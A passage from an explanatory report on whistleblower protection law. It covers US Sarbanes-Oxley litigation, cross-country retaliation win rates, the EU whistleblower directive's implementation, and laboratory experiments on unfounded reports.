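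The case then went back to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which threw out the verdict because of the words "tended to affect in any way" in the jury instructions. The jurors seem to have had trouble with this wording. During their deliberations, they asked the judge who counted as "UBS". It could mean only the person who made the final decision, or it could include colleagues who had urged that person to fire Murray or simply failed to defend him. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about Murray's reports had affected the decision in any way because of them.

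The appeals court traced the disputed phrase to a case about the 1989 law for federal employees. Under that law, an employee can show that a disclosure was a contributing factor just by proving that the official knew about it and acted against the employee within a reasonable time. The majority held that Sarbanes-Oxley requires more. Murray asked the Supreme Court to review the case again, but it declined in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog.

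A whistleblower at a New York bank must therefore meet the stricter test, while one in Chicago or San Francisco may benefit from the broader wording that courts there have used. The difference matters most when the employer has another plausible reason for the dismissal, as UBS did with its cost-cutting campaign. The broader wording doesn't help people who lose because they filed late or reported misconduct the law doesn't cover.

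It can also be hard to say who won, as in Murray's case. A researcher would have counted it as a win after the jury's verdict in 2017, a loss in 2022, a win in early 2024 and a loss in 2025. When the appeals court threw out the verdict for the second time, UBS also no longer had to pay Murray's legal bills, Claims Journal reported. The case ended in a settlement, so a win rate based on final decisions would leave it out.

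### Other courts and other countries

*Are whistleblowing laws working?* (Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest comparison. The Government Accountability Project, a US group that represents whistleblowers, and the International Bar Association searched for retaliation decisions in 37 countries with national whistleblower laws. They found none in 22 of the countries. Some of those laws were new, and some governments don't publish decisions, but Israel had no reported cases more than 20 years after it passed its law.

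Across all 37 countries, whistleblowers won 80 of the 379 cases that were decided on their merits, or 21%. The table lists the countries with the most cases, plus Serbia, and leaves out settlements and withdrawals.

| Claims | Decided | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, one year | 224 | 31 | 14% |
| US federal employees, fiscal 2016 | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| US private sector, federal laws, 2018 | 29 | 5 | 17% |
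| South Africa, 2003–2019 | 33 | 7 | 21% |
| Japan, since 2006 | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| Serbia, 2017–2019 | 15 | 12 | 80% |

Three countries with few cases push up the overall rate. Whistleblowers won 12 of 15 cases in Serbia, all six in Romania and the only one in Norway. Without them, the rate falls from 21% to about 17%.

The win rate also depends on whether researchers count cases lost on procedural grounds. Of the 100 US federal employees, 35 lost this way, and excluding them raises the win rate from 7% to 11%. In the sample of 29 US private-sector cases, the same change raises it from 17% to 31%. Only three of those 29 cases were under Sarbanes-Oxley, and many of the others involved truck drivers and railway workers. All 29 had reached a judge or a court, so the sample leaves out people who gave up after OSHA dismissed their claims.

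Feinstein and her coauthors used 2016 data for federal employees because the Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum in 2017 and could no longer issue final decisions. Employees whose appeals were stuck there had neither won nor lost, so they would not have appeared in any win rate. The US figures also leave out claims under state laws, which workers bring in 50 separate court systems under rules that range from New Jersey's broad statute to Georgia's very limited protection for private employees.

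In Japan, the low win rate understates how often workers got relief, because judges sometimes ruled that the employer had abused its authority without deciding whether it had broken the whistleblower law. Including these rulings, Feinstein and colleagues found that about a third of the people who had sued under that law got some relief.

Whistleblowers in Canada need an official's permission to take a retaliation case to the special tribunal, and few get it. Between 2005 and January 2020, the official's office received 358 complaints and let only eight people through. Five of them settled, and whistleblowers lost both of the cases that were decided. Each of those two cases took more than six years.

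Whistleblowers also don't win more often under laws that look better on paper. The study scored each law against 20 best practices, such as a favourable burden of proof and protection for people who report anonymously. The United States scored 16, one of the highest results, although most of its whistleblowers lost. Norway scored 1, but the only Norwegian whistleblower in the study won. One win is weak evidence, and Norwegian workers already had strong protection under ordinary employment law. Still, the win rate could fall even if a government adopted all 20 practices, because a generous law may attract claims that nobody would have brought under a less generous one.

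Even people who win may get little. The researchers found award details for three of the five winners in the US private-sector cases. One received about $890,000, including $225,000 in punitive damages. Another received $50,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages on top of lost pay. The third had been awarded only about $2,000, with punitive damages still to be decided. Cases in the countries studied took between a year and a decade. In New Zealand and South Africa, a whistleblower who loses may have to pay the employer's legal costs.

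In Britain, a worker can win a whistleblowing claim and still be found to have been fairly dismissed. Feinstein and her coauthors cite a parliamentary group's 2020 report on employment tribunals in England and Wales, which found that nearly a quarter of women with successful whistleblowing claims were told that their dismissal had not been unfair.

### Can a good law have a low win rate?

Suppose 100 workers bring claims. Thirty have strong cases with an 80% chance of winning, and 70 have weak ones with a 5% chance. If a judge decided them all, about 28 workers would win. Now suppose employers settle 25 of the strong cases and 20 workers with weak cases give up. The judge decides the remaining 55 and finds for six or seven workers, a win rate of about 12%. But counting settlements, about 32 of the 100 workers receive something, compared with 28 if the judge had decided every case.

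This explains only part of the low win rate. Even if every worker who settled with an employer in Moberly's period would otherwise have won, the win rate would have been only 16.7%. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA dismissed 58% of claims, so most would have failed even if everyone who settled, withdrew or moved to federal court had a winning case. So most of these workers lost either because their claims were weak or because OSHA and the law were too strict.

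Settlements aren't a reliable sign of a strong claim. About 17% of the employers who won at OSHA in Moberly's study settled afterwards, perhaps because paying the worker cost less than a hearing. One employers' lawyer said some companies settled claims they considered baseless because they feared the publicity. Withdrawals are ambiguous too. Of the 92 workers who withdrew their cases from judges, 45 said they were going to federal court, while six admitted they couldn't prove the basic elements of retaliation.

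Moberly concluded that he could not tell from his data whether workers had filed good claims or bad ones. But the data do show that some workers lost for reasons unrelated to the strength of their evidence. For example, a claim filed one day after the 90-day deadline can fail even if the worker suffered the same retaliation as someone who filed on time.

Other workers who take legal action against employers also usually lose. In US federal courts between 1979 and 2000, plaintiffs won 13% of decided employment cases, compared with 62% of cases about injuries and contracts. The federal agency that handles discrimination complaints found for the worker in 5% to 14% of the cases it decided from 2003 to 2005, depending on the type of complaint. Employers usually hold most of the documents and can nearly always point to another reason for a dismissal. Whistleblowers under Sarbanes-Oxley did worse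 than most of these groups, but they share part of their difficulty with other workers who bring claims against employers.

Deterrence can also lower the win rate. In a hypothetical example, employers punish 100 whistleblowers a year, and all of them bring claims. Forty are fired openly for reporting, and 60% of them win. The other 60 suffer something easier to disguise, such as a poor appraisal, and 10% of them win. The overall win rate is 30%. If the law then deters 30 of the 40 open firings, only 70 people bring claims and 12 of them win. The win rate falls to 17% because the law prevented those 30 firings.

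There is some evidence that this happens. In the surveys of federal employees, retaliation shifted towards less obvious forms after the 1989 act. Employers may also fear these laws more than the win rates justify. After a few workers won early Sarbanes-Oxley cases, two employers' lawyers called one of the decisions a "foreboding omnipresence" for companies that had hoped for a narrow reading of the act. Lawyers have an interest in alarming their clients, but a company that believes them may hesitate to fire a whistleblower.

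We can't measure deterrence by counting claims, because there is no claim to count when an employer decides not to retaliate. The best evidence is still the study of workplace injuries by Johnson and colleagues, in which laws with weaker penalties had less effect. Sarbanes-Oxley has no punitive damages, so it is risky to infer from workers' low success rate that the law deters employers.

In the first section's example, a fifth of claimants won, and compensation reduced the expected loss from retaliation by 6%. OSHA's recent win rate is almost exactly the same if settlements count as wins. If only findings for the worker count, about 1% of claims succeed, and the reduction falls to 0.3%.

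The true figure at this stage is probably between the two, because workers usually settle for less than they asked for. Moberly requested the settlement amounts from the Department of Labor but had not received them when he published. Some workers who moved to federal court will also have won, which would raise the figure a little. Even so, if these laws make reporting much safer, they must do it mainly by deterring employers from retaliating.

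Compensation is probably worth even less to federal employees. In the 2010 survey, only 4% of those who described retaliation or threats had filed an action with the Merit Systems Protection Board. If those who filed had the same 7% chance of winning as the employees whose cases the Board decided in 2016, about three in every 1,000 victims would win a ruling. This estimate leaves out victims who get help through settlements or the Special Counsel.

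### Do potential whistleblowers know the odds?

A low success rate for claims can discourage workers from reporting only if they have some idea of it. The New Zealand polls and the surveys of US federal employees showed that many workers know little about the law, and people who haven't heard of a law are unlikely to know how often claims under it succeed.

In the 1992 federal survey, most witnesses who believed their rights would help them were no more likely to report than those who didn't believe this. This suggests that most people's decisions didn't depend much on their chances in a legal dispute. The evidence is indirect, because a general belief that rights would help isn't the same as knowing that 7% of claimants win. A direct test would be to tell some randomly chosen employees the true figure and see whether they became less willing to report.

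Feinstein and her coauthors write that employees have risked retaliation because they thought they had genuine protection, and then lost their careers. If many people report because they overestimate their protection, honest information about the odds of winning a retaliation claim would reduce reporting, at least until the law improved.

Workers may still learn indirectly how rarely these claims succeed. A lawyer who handles them will know, and may advise a client to keep quiet or may refuse to take the case unless paid in advance. Colleagues who watch a whistleblower lose will remember it. They are less likely to hear about a settlement, because settlements are usually private.

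The study recommends that governments publish retaliation decisions in searchable databases, which would help lawyers and make courts easier to hold to account. But publishing only the decisions would make the odds look worse than they are. Someone who read all of OSHA's Sarbanes-Oxley decisions from 2018 to 2023 would find nine wins and 466 dismissals, and could easily miss the 156 people who settled. Publishing typical settlement amounts, without names, would also help workers judge whether a settlement is likely to replace a year's pay or only a few weeks'.

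## What have the EU's national whistleblower laws changed?

In 2018, only 13 of the EU's 27 current member states had a comprehensive whistleblower law, according to *Raising the Floor* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network. All 27 have one now because a 2019 directive required it. Authorities in several countries are receiving more reports, but their published figures mostly start after the new laws took effect. The directive also created new places to report along with new protection, so it is hard to tell whether European workers have become more willing to speak up.

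### What the directive requires

Directive 2019/1937 sets minimum rules for protecting whistleblowers that each EU country must write into its own law. It followed scandals such as LuxLeaks, in which insiders exposed tax deals between Luxembourg and large companies. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including public procurement, financial services, product safety, the environment, public health and data protection. The EU has since extended it to breaches of the AI Act. Countries don't have to protect people who report breaches of purely national law, and the directive leaves national security to the member states.

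The directive protects many more kinds of people than Sarbanes-Oxley does. A technical annex to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* lists civil servants, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as people who have left a job or not yet started it. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a reasonable belief is enough, and the person's motive doesn't matter. People who report anonymously keep their protection if someone later identifies them (Transparency International EU, 2024).

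Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, and every country must name authorities that accept external reports. The directive encourages people to report internally first but lets them go straight to an authority. It protects someone who goes public, for instance by talking to a journalist, only if earlier reports led to no action or if the breach poses an imminent danger to the public.

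Whoever receives a report has seven days to acknowledge it and three months to tell the whistleblower what has happened since. Authorities can take six months in justified cases, according to EUbusiness. These deadlines address the common belief that nothing will be done, but a company can meet both without really investigating.

The biggest difference from American law is the burden of proof. Trevor Murray had to show that his reports contributed to his dismissal. Under the directive, a worker only has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

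The directive is less clear about what the employer must prove. Suppose a bank clerk reports money laundering, and the bank responds by checking two years of her expense claims. It finds a taxi ride that she shouldn't have charged and fires her. If the bank only needs a good reason for the dismissal, the taxi ride may be enough. If it must prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with her report, it will probably lose, because it would not otherwise have looked at her expenses. The Government Accountability Project reads the directive in the stricter way, but Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, describe its wording, "duly justified grounds", as ambiguous.

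### Late laws and large fines

Only four countries passed their laws by the deadline of 17 December 2021, as Nowers recounts in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (2026). The European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened proceedings against 24 countries and took six of them to the Court of Justice. In April 2024 the court fined Poland €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day without a law, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *ECJ fines Poland for failing to implement EU Directive on Whistleblowing*.

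The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) gives the fines for the other five countries: €34 million for Germany, €2.3 million for the Czech Republic, €1.75 million for Hungary, €500,000 for Estonia and €375,000 for Luxembourg. Together with Poland's lump sum, the fines total about €46 million. Most of these countries had passed a law by the time the court ruled. Germany's took effect in July 2023, about a year and a half late, and Estonia's in September 2024.

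All these fines were for lateness. In July 2024 the Commission published a review of 24 of the new laws and found many errors in their content. About half the countries, for example, had wrongly defined the breaches that affect the EU's own finances, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024). By April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action over such errors, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026).

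The Commission has been quicker to act when a government tried to take protection away. When Slovakia's government moved to abolish the country's whistleblower office, the Commission opened a case against Slovakia. It closed the case after the government backed down, according to Pravda's *Brusel ukončil konanie proti Slovensku po zrušení zmien v ochrane oznamovateľov*.

### How good are the new laws?

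*Raising the Floor* compared the laws in force in each country at the end of 2025 with 20 standards. A law got one point for each standard it met, half a point where the protection had important gaps, and nothing where the protection was missing or could not work. The average score was 14.2. Cyprus and Romania scored highest, with 18, and Germany scored lowest, with 10. In 2018, six of the countries had scored below 5.

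The table shows how many of the 27 countries met some of the standards and their component parts.

| What the law should do | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect people other than employees | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Forbid all kinds of retaliation | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Override gag clauses in contracts | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Offer temporary relief while a case is pending | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| Make the employer disprove retaliation | 9 | 4 | 14 |
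| Set penalties strong enough to deter | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Compensate the victim in full | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Restore the victim's job or status | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Protect reports made as part of a person's normal work | 2 | 4 | 21 |

Nearly all the laws forbid retaliation against a wide range of people. They do much less to help a victim win a claim (w in the first section's formula) and recover what they lost (c). Many also have weak penalties, and weak penalties seem to have limited the effect of American laws on workplace safety.

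The last row of the table concerns a very common kind of report. A quality controller at a food factory may tell the production manager about contaminated meat because that is her job. In most EU countries, the law protects her only if she used an official channel. If the manager fires her before she uses one, she may have no claim under the whistleblower law.

Germany's law got no points for the burden of proof, compensation, temporary relief or legal costs. It doesn't require companies or authorities to set up channels for anonymous reports, and the maximum fine for retaliation is €50,000, half of what the government first planned, according to heise online's *Late whistleblower protection*. In Poland, protection begins only when someone submits a formal report, so an employer who notices a worker collecting evidence or asking for advice can dismiss them before they report. *Raising the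 Floor* criticises Italy and Portugal, among other countries, for restricting people's freedom to go straight to an authority, and Sweden for limiting the use of documents as evidence in court.

Some countries have gone further than the directive requires. Bulgaria's authority can certify someone as a whistleblower, which freezes any alleged retaliation until an inspection or a court case is over. Slovakia's whistleblower office can pay for a private lawyer. Slovenia links its remedies to unemployment benefits. American workers filed more safety complaints when unemployment benefits rose, which suggests that Slovenia's may be one of the more useful additions.

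The total scores are a rough guide at best. Every standard counts equally, so a country gets as many points for educating the public about its law as for making employers disprove retaliation. Romania shares first place even though it got no points for the burden of proof. The report is also inconsistent in places. One annex gives Slovakia and Sweden full marks for temporary relief, but another lists them among the countries where such relief is missing or limited. Feinstein and colleagues found with a similar list that higher scores don't mean whistleblowers win more often.

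### How the laws work in practice

*How Effective is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026) examined what happens when people rely on these laws. It drew on court cases, the work of national authorities and contributions from 19 national experts. According to Nowers's summary, penalties ranged from €15 to €1 million, but authorities rarely imposed them and usually chose amounts near the bottom of the range. Victims of retaliation rarely got their jobs back. Authorities also handled few reports that they formally recognised as whistleblowing, perhaps because people didn't know about the law or because officials interpreted it narrowly.

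A research project called VoiceGuard interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers, judges and psychologists, in six countries. Many described internal channels that accepted reports but never acted on them. Retaliation often took the form of isolation, bullying or blacklisting, which employment law handles less well than dismissal. Luxembourg was an exception: 80% of respondents there thought their report had been handled professionally, and 60% felt safe from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. But the study included so few whistleblowers that Luxembourg's 80% could be four people out of five.

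Many of the same experts worked on both *Raising the Floor* and the report on practice, and the organisations behind them campaign for whistleblowers. The two reports' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had reached the same conclusions. NEIWA (2026), the network of public authorities that receive reports and handle requests for protection, provides better support. It also found weak penalties, uneven use of the new burden of proof and a lack of measures to stop retaliation before a court decides. It added that companies have often concentrated on meeting the formal requirements, so they have reporting channels that employees don't trust.

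The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* concluded that the new laws were generally an important step forward in Latvia, Romania, Italy, Denmark and France, with clearer rules and stronger channels. But people still feared retaliation, cases took a long time, and small companies often lacked the money and expertise to run a channel well. These findings are the views of organisations. The EESC consulted 84 of them, including 67 during in-person and online visits in February and March 2026. Of the 40 that completed a questionnaire, a third were public authorities, some of which may have been judging their own work, and only four were business or employer groups.

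### Are more people reporting?

Whistleblower reports to authorities in at least three EU countries rose sharply in 2025. France's Defender of Rights, a public watchdog, received 519 whistleblower complaints in 2024 and more than 900 in 2025, according to Modern Ghana's *Whistleblowing is on the rise in France*. Reports to Ireland's tax authority rose from 171 in 2024 to 241 in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Protected disclosures made to Revenue up 40% in 2025* (2026). Denmark's national whistleblower scheme received 282 reports in 2025, 51% more than the year before, according to GRIP's *Denmark’s National Whistleblower Scheme sees record number of reports during 2025*.

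These increases came several years after the directive's deadline, so they can't show what happened when the laws took effect. They suggest that people are gradually finding out about the channels. The Defender of Rights attributed part of the French increase to greater awareness of the rules introduced in 2022. Some of the increases may also come from complaints that people would once have taken elsewhere.

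The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is an industry survey of companies' internal reporting channels. In the median European organisation, reports per 100 employees rose from 0.53 in 2022 to 0.63 in 2023, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Directive spurs surge in whistleblowing reports*. In the UK, which had left the EU and didn't have to adopt the directive, they fell from 0.53 to 0.43. Each change amounts to about one report a year in an organisation with 1,000 employees.

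This is a weak natural experiment, with Britain as the control group. Half of the gap comes from the fall in Britain, which has no obvious explanation. The four countries that met the deadline already had their laws before 2022, while Germany's was in force for only half of 2023 and Poland's and Estonia's came later still. The mix of companies may also have changed, because the directive forced many companies that had never had a reporting channel to set one up.

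Even a reliable increase in reports would not show that protection caused it. Suppose 40 people a year at a company used to tell their managers about wrongdoing, and nobody kept a record. The company then opens a reporting channel, and 30 of the 40 use it. Recorded reports rise from zero to 30, although no additional person has spoken up. Those 30 reports may still be more useful than the old conversations, because someone has to acknowledge them and follow up.

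Researchers could use the 50-worker threshold to separate the effect of internal reporting channels from the effect of protection against retaliation. Smaller companies generally don't need a channel, but their workers have the same protection. A survey could ask people at companies with 40 to 49 workers and at companies with 50 to 59 whether they had seen wrongdoing and reported it. If those at the larger companies reported more often, the channel would be the likely reason. A rise in reporting at the smaller companies after a law took effect would suggest that protection or the new external channels had an effect. Researchers could also compare countries that passed their laws late with countries that met the deadline, since German workers went a year and a half without rights that workers in the latter already had.

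Such a survey would need a baseline from before the laws. The EESC cites a 2017 Eurobarometer, a regular EU opinion poll, in which 5% of Europeans had experienced or witnessed corruption and 81% of those had not reported it. The EESC attributes this mainly to fear of retaliation. But the poll covered the general public, so it probably included people with no job at stake, such as patients whose doctor had asked for a bribe. In a Commission consultation the same year, 85% of respondents thought that fear of the consequences meant workers rarely or very rarely reported threats to the public. People who answer such consultations tend to have strong views, and this question was about other people's behaviour.

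The evidence on fear and awareness since then is mostly impressions. The EESC's study group heard that fear persists and knowledge of the law is limited, and NEIWA listed lack of awareness, fear of subtle retaliation and doubts about follow-up as common obstacles. People gave much the same reasons for staying silent before the directive, and neither source measures whether those reasons have become less common.

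National governments send the Commission figures on whistleblower reports each year, but the directive doesn't specify clearly what each authority must count. According to NEIWA, many governments therefore send partial figures that can't be compared across countries. NEIWA wants the EU to require every external channel to collect and publish the same data.

### Should the EU reopen the directive?

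The Commission has been evaluating the directive since August 2025. It ran a public questionnaire from January to April 2026, and Nowers expected the final report by the end of the year. On 27 November 2026, experts from the member states met in Brussels to discuss how the laws were working. Their agenda included the preliminary findings of a study for the evaluation, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije).

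The evaluation could lead to a proposal to amend the directive, and people who want stronger protection disagree about whether to welcome that. NEIWA wants the directive amended to cover serious breaches of national law, require authorities to accept anonymous reports, set minimum standards for penalties and provide income support for whistleblowers who lose their pay. It also wants the directive to mention corruption explicitly. Corruption isn't on the list of fields that every country must cover, and NEIWA says some bodies have ignored reports of it for that reason.

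Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* argues against revising the EU directive, because the main weaknesses are in national laws and their enforcement. Nowers and Terracol also fear that a revision would weaken the rules. The EU is trying to reduce the burden of regulation on companies, and they expect business groups to ask that internal reporting channels be required only at companies with at least 250 employees, instead of 50. They want the Commission to publish guidance and take countries to court instead.

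The Commission could achieve a lot without an amendment. For example, it could test the burden of proof in court, which it has not yet done. If the Court of Justice ruled that employers must show that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report, every national court would have to follow that reading. A ruling that any justified reason for the dismissal is enough would make the case for changing the text much stronger.

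Guidance and lawsuits can't extend the directive to breaches of national law or oblige a country to accept anonymous reports. Governments can add these protections themselves, and many have extended their laws beyond EU matters. In the countries that haven't, workers have to figure out whether a problem falls under EU law before they know whether they are protected.

A threshold of 250 employees would exempt companies with 50 to 249 employees from running a reporting channel. Their workers could still go to an authority, but most employees prefer to tell someone inside the organisation first. The EESC suggests letting small companies share a channel or use one run for their whole sector, which would reduce their costs and still give their workers somewhere to report.

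## Does stronger protection invite unfounded reports?

A worker who expects to be fired for poor performance can gain from reporting wrongdoing that never happened. Under the EU directive, for example, the employer would then have to justify the dismissal in court. If many workers did this, investigators might stop following up reports because so many led nowhere, and misconduct would become safer. In laboratory experiments, protection has led participants to file many more unfounded reports, but there is much less evidence that this happens in real workplaces.

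*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) collects complaints from people who deal with whistleblowers. One is a prediction, in a 1996 study of New York City's government, that "poorly performing employees" would file claims to keep their jobs as long as possible. Another critic described workers who raised problems "to gain personal protection for marginal performance", but admitted that the problems had some merit, so a report made for selfish reasons may still be well founded.

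Employers' judgements of who performs poorly aren't always reliable. In the 1992 survey of US federal employees, almost half of those who described retaliation had received a poor appraisal. An outsider may struggle to tell whether someone with a poor appraisal is a weak worker who reported for protection or a good worker whose manager marked them down for reporting.

### An experiment with employers, employees and prosecutors

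The economists Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested the objection in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. They published the final version as *Whistleblower protection* (2020), but the detailed figures here come from the 2018 working paper. The 600 participants, nearly all students, played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions.

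The employer first chose whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned the employer 50 points and harmed the third party. The employee then chose whether to ask the prosecutor to investigate. Employees made this choice for both a guilty employer and an innocent one, which showed who was willing to file an unfounded report. The prosecutor decided whether to investigate, knowing only whether the employee had filed a report. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee.

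Employees earned 40 points if they kept their job and nothing if they lost it. In each round, an employee had an even chance of being productive, producing 80 points for the employer, or unproductive, producing 30. A replacement produced 70, so the employer gained 40 points by replacing an unproductive employee and lost 10 by replacing a productive one.

The researchers tested four versions of protection from dismissal. In the first, employees had none. In the second, any report protected them. In the third, the report also had to lead to an investigation, and in the fourth, the investigation had to confirm the misconduct. The table leaves out the third version, where people behaved much as they did in the second.

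| | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 19% |
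| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Employers of productive employees who broke the rule | 42% | 56% | 46% |
| Employers of unproductive employees who broke the rule | 38% | 39% | 20% |

Without protection, employers in the game dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported, although each dismissal lost them 10 points. They dismissed only 1% of those who kept quiet. Protection removed the danger of retaliation, and employees reported more of the real misconduct.

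They also filed far more unfounded reports. Unproductive employees had an obvious reason, since the employer would otherwise replace them. But 38% of productive employees did the same, which is harder to explain. Ten participants always filed an unfounded report when they were productive, while 16 never did. The ten were more risk-averse on average, so they may have been trying to protect themselves against dismissal, even though it almost never happened.

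### Why protection did not catch more offenders

Prosecutors lost 10 points if they investigated a guilty employer and 20 if they investigated an innocent one. If they did nothing, they lost 20 points when the employer was guilty and none when the employer was innocent. If p is the chance that a report is true, prosecutors lose an average of 10p + 20(1 − p) points by investigating and 20p by doing nothing. They lose fewer points on average by investigating when p is above two-thirds.

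Without protection, 71% of reports were true, just enough to make an investigation worthwhile. When any report brought protection, only 58% were true, and a prosecutor who cared only about points would have ignored every report. Most prosecutors didn't ignore them all, perhaps because some also cared about the third party, but the share of reports investigated fell from 73% in the first ten rounds to 57% in the last ten.

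The published rates allow a rough estimate of how many offenders prosecutors caught. Suppose employers break the rule 100 times. Without protection, employees report about 70 of these cases. Prosecutors investigate 93% of reported cases and 19% of unreported ones, and catch about 71 offenders. When any report brings protection, employees report about 92 cases. But prosecutors investigate only 65% of reported cases and 18% of unreported ones, so they catch about 61 offenders, roughly 10 fewer than without protection.

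Employers had no reason to behave better under this kind of protection. Misconduct was somewhat more common than with no protection, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Protection based on belief or on fact

An earlier version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), calls the two kinds of protection "belief-based" and "fact-based". Belief-based protection uses the reasonable-belief standard of US and EU law, while fact-based protection covers only people whose reports prove true. In the experiment, fact-based protection almost eliminated the additional unfounded reports, and employees still reported most real misconduct. The 2017 version concluded that stricter requirements led to better outcomes.

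They later became more cautious. In 2018 they described the fact-based version as a benchmark, not a policy recommendation. In the abstract of the 2020 article they no longer mention unfounded reports. They say detection and deterrence failed to improve mainly because prosecutors were less inclined to investigate when protection was in place.

The figures support that change of emphasis. Judging from the rates in the table, about 75% of reports were true under fact-based protection, slightly more than with no protection. Yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of these reports, compared with 93% when employees had no protection. Prosecutors seem to have become suspicious simply because employees had something to gain, since unfounded reports can't explain the gap.

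The experiment also favoured fact-based protection, because employees always knew whether the employer was guilty. A real accountant may see a strange payment without knowing what it was for. If the law protects her only when fraud is proved, she may say nothing. Even a correct report can take years to confirm. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention Heinisch, a German nurse who was right about wrongdoing at her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

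The researchers tested one part of this problem by making investigations miss 30% of real misconduct. Employees reported slightly less than under perfect fact-based protection, but the difference could be due to chance. Employers of productive employees broke the rule 65% of the time, up from 46%. So the advantage of fact-based protection depends heavily on accurate investigations.

Existing laws also have two safeguards, both missing from the experiment, against weak workers who file unfounded reports to keep their jobs. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company that recorded the poor performance before the report has a good defence, because it can show that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. The law also protects only workers who reasonably believe what they report. This excludes anyone who knows that a report is false, although that may be hard to prove in court.

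### What happens when every report leads to an investigation

*The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025) describes a similar experiment without a prosecutor. A manager could embezzle money from a third party, and an employee could report the manager. Every report led to an investigation, in which the manager lost 10 points and, if guilty, was fined another 60.

The manager and employee then played a trust game. The manager could send the employee up to 60 points, which the researchers tripled, and the employee decided how many to send back. A manager who didn't trust the employee could take up to 30 points from them instead. With immunity, the manager couldn't take points from an employee who had reported. With anonymity, the manager found out about a report only after the trust game. The 147 students played eight rounds without immunity and then eight with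 it, and some sessions had anonymity throughout.

| | Neither | Immunity | Anonymity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who reported real embezzlement | 72% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Employees who filed unfounded reports | 13% | 31% | 22% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Managers who sent the employee points | 30% | 26% | 34% | 17% |

In this experiment, protection deterred misconduct even though unfounded reports rose sharply. Immunity accounted for most of the effect, and anonymity alone produced no statistically significant changes. The contrast with the other experiment suggests that unfounded reports do the most damage when they lead investigators to stop looking.

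With both kinds of protection, only about one report in seven was true, partly because few managers still embezzled. Even if employees had filed unfounded reports at a rate of 13%, the rate without protection, more than 60% of all reports would have been unfounded. An agency that took the low share of true reports as proof that employees were abusing the system, and investigated less, could bring the embezzlement back.

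The "hidden costs" in the title are the lost cooperation shown in the last row. Managers who had embezzled were more willing to send points after an employee kept quiet about it, apparently because they took silence as a sign of loyalty. With both kinds of protection, employees reported every remaining case, so managers never saw this silence. Silence was a poor guide, though, because employees who had kept quiet were no more likely to send back a profit.

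Losing trust that depends on covering up theft might not harm a company. The drop in cooperation is also uncertain, because only 19 people played managers in the anonymous sessions. Immunity always came in the second half, so the managers' experience in earlier rounds may also have made them less trusting.

### How colleagues treat a whistleblower

Colleagues may lose trust in a whistleblower too. Sommerfeldt (2021), in *Who Gets Stitches?*, asked 227 business students to imagine installing sprinklers for a landscaping company. One member of their team had reported another for misconduct, and the company had removed the offender. The students then divided 30 hours of work between working with the whistleblower, working with an uninvolved colleague, and working alone.

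When the students knew who the whistleblower was, they chose to spend 9.3 hours with that person and 12.3 with the other colleague. If the whistleblower had received a $300 reward, the students chose to spend 7.8 hours with the whistleblower, whom they also rated as more selfish. When the students didn't know who had reported, they chose to spend a little over ten hours with each colleague, whether or not there was a reward.

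Sommerfeldt concluded that hiding the whistleblower's identity makes people suspicious of the whole team, but the total time that students wanted to spend with their two colleagues stayed between 20 and 22 hours in every version. Many students who couldn't tell the colleagues apart gave ten hours to each of them and ten to themselves. Hiding the name mainly shifted some of the students' avoidance from the whistleblower to the innocent colleague.

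A second experiment with 156 accounting students supports the conclusion better. This time the team had seven people, and after the company removed the offender, students could choose up to three colleagues for their next job. Those who knew who had reported picked an average of 2.4 people from their team. Those who didn't know picked only 1.7, filled the other places with strangers, and were more likely to think that anyone on the team might report someone in future. That expectation could weaken cooperation, but it could also discourage misconduct, which Sommerfeldt didn't measure. Because the students were only imagining the job, the revised paper, Sommerfeldt (2025), *Who Gets Stitches?*, has "willingness to work with others" in its title instead of "cooperation".

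### Making it harder to guess who reported

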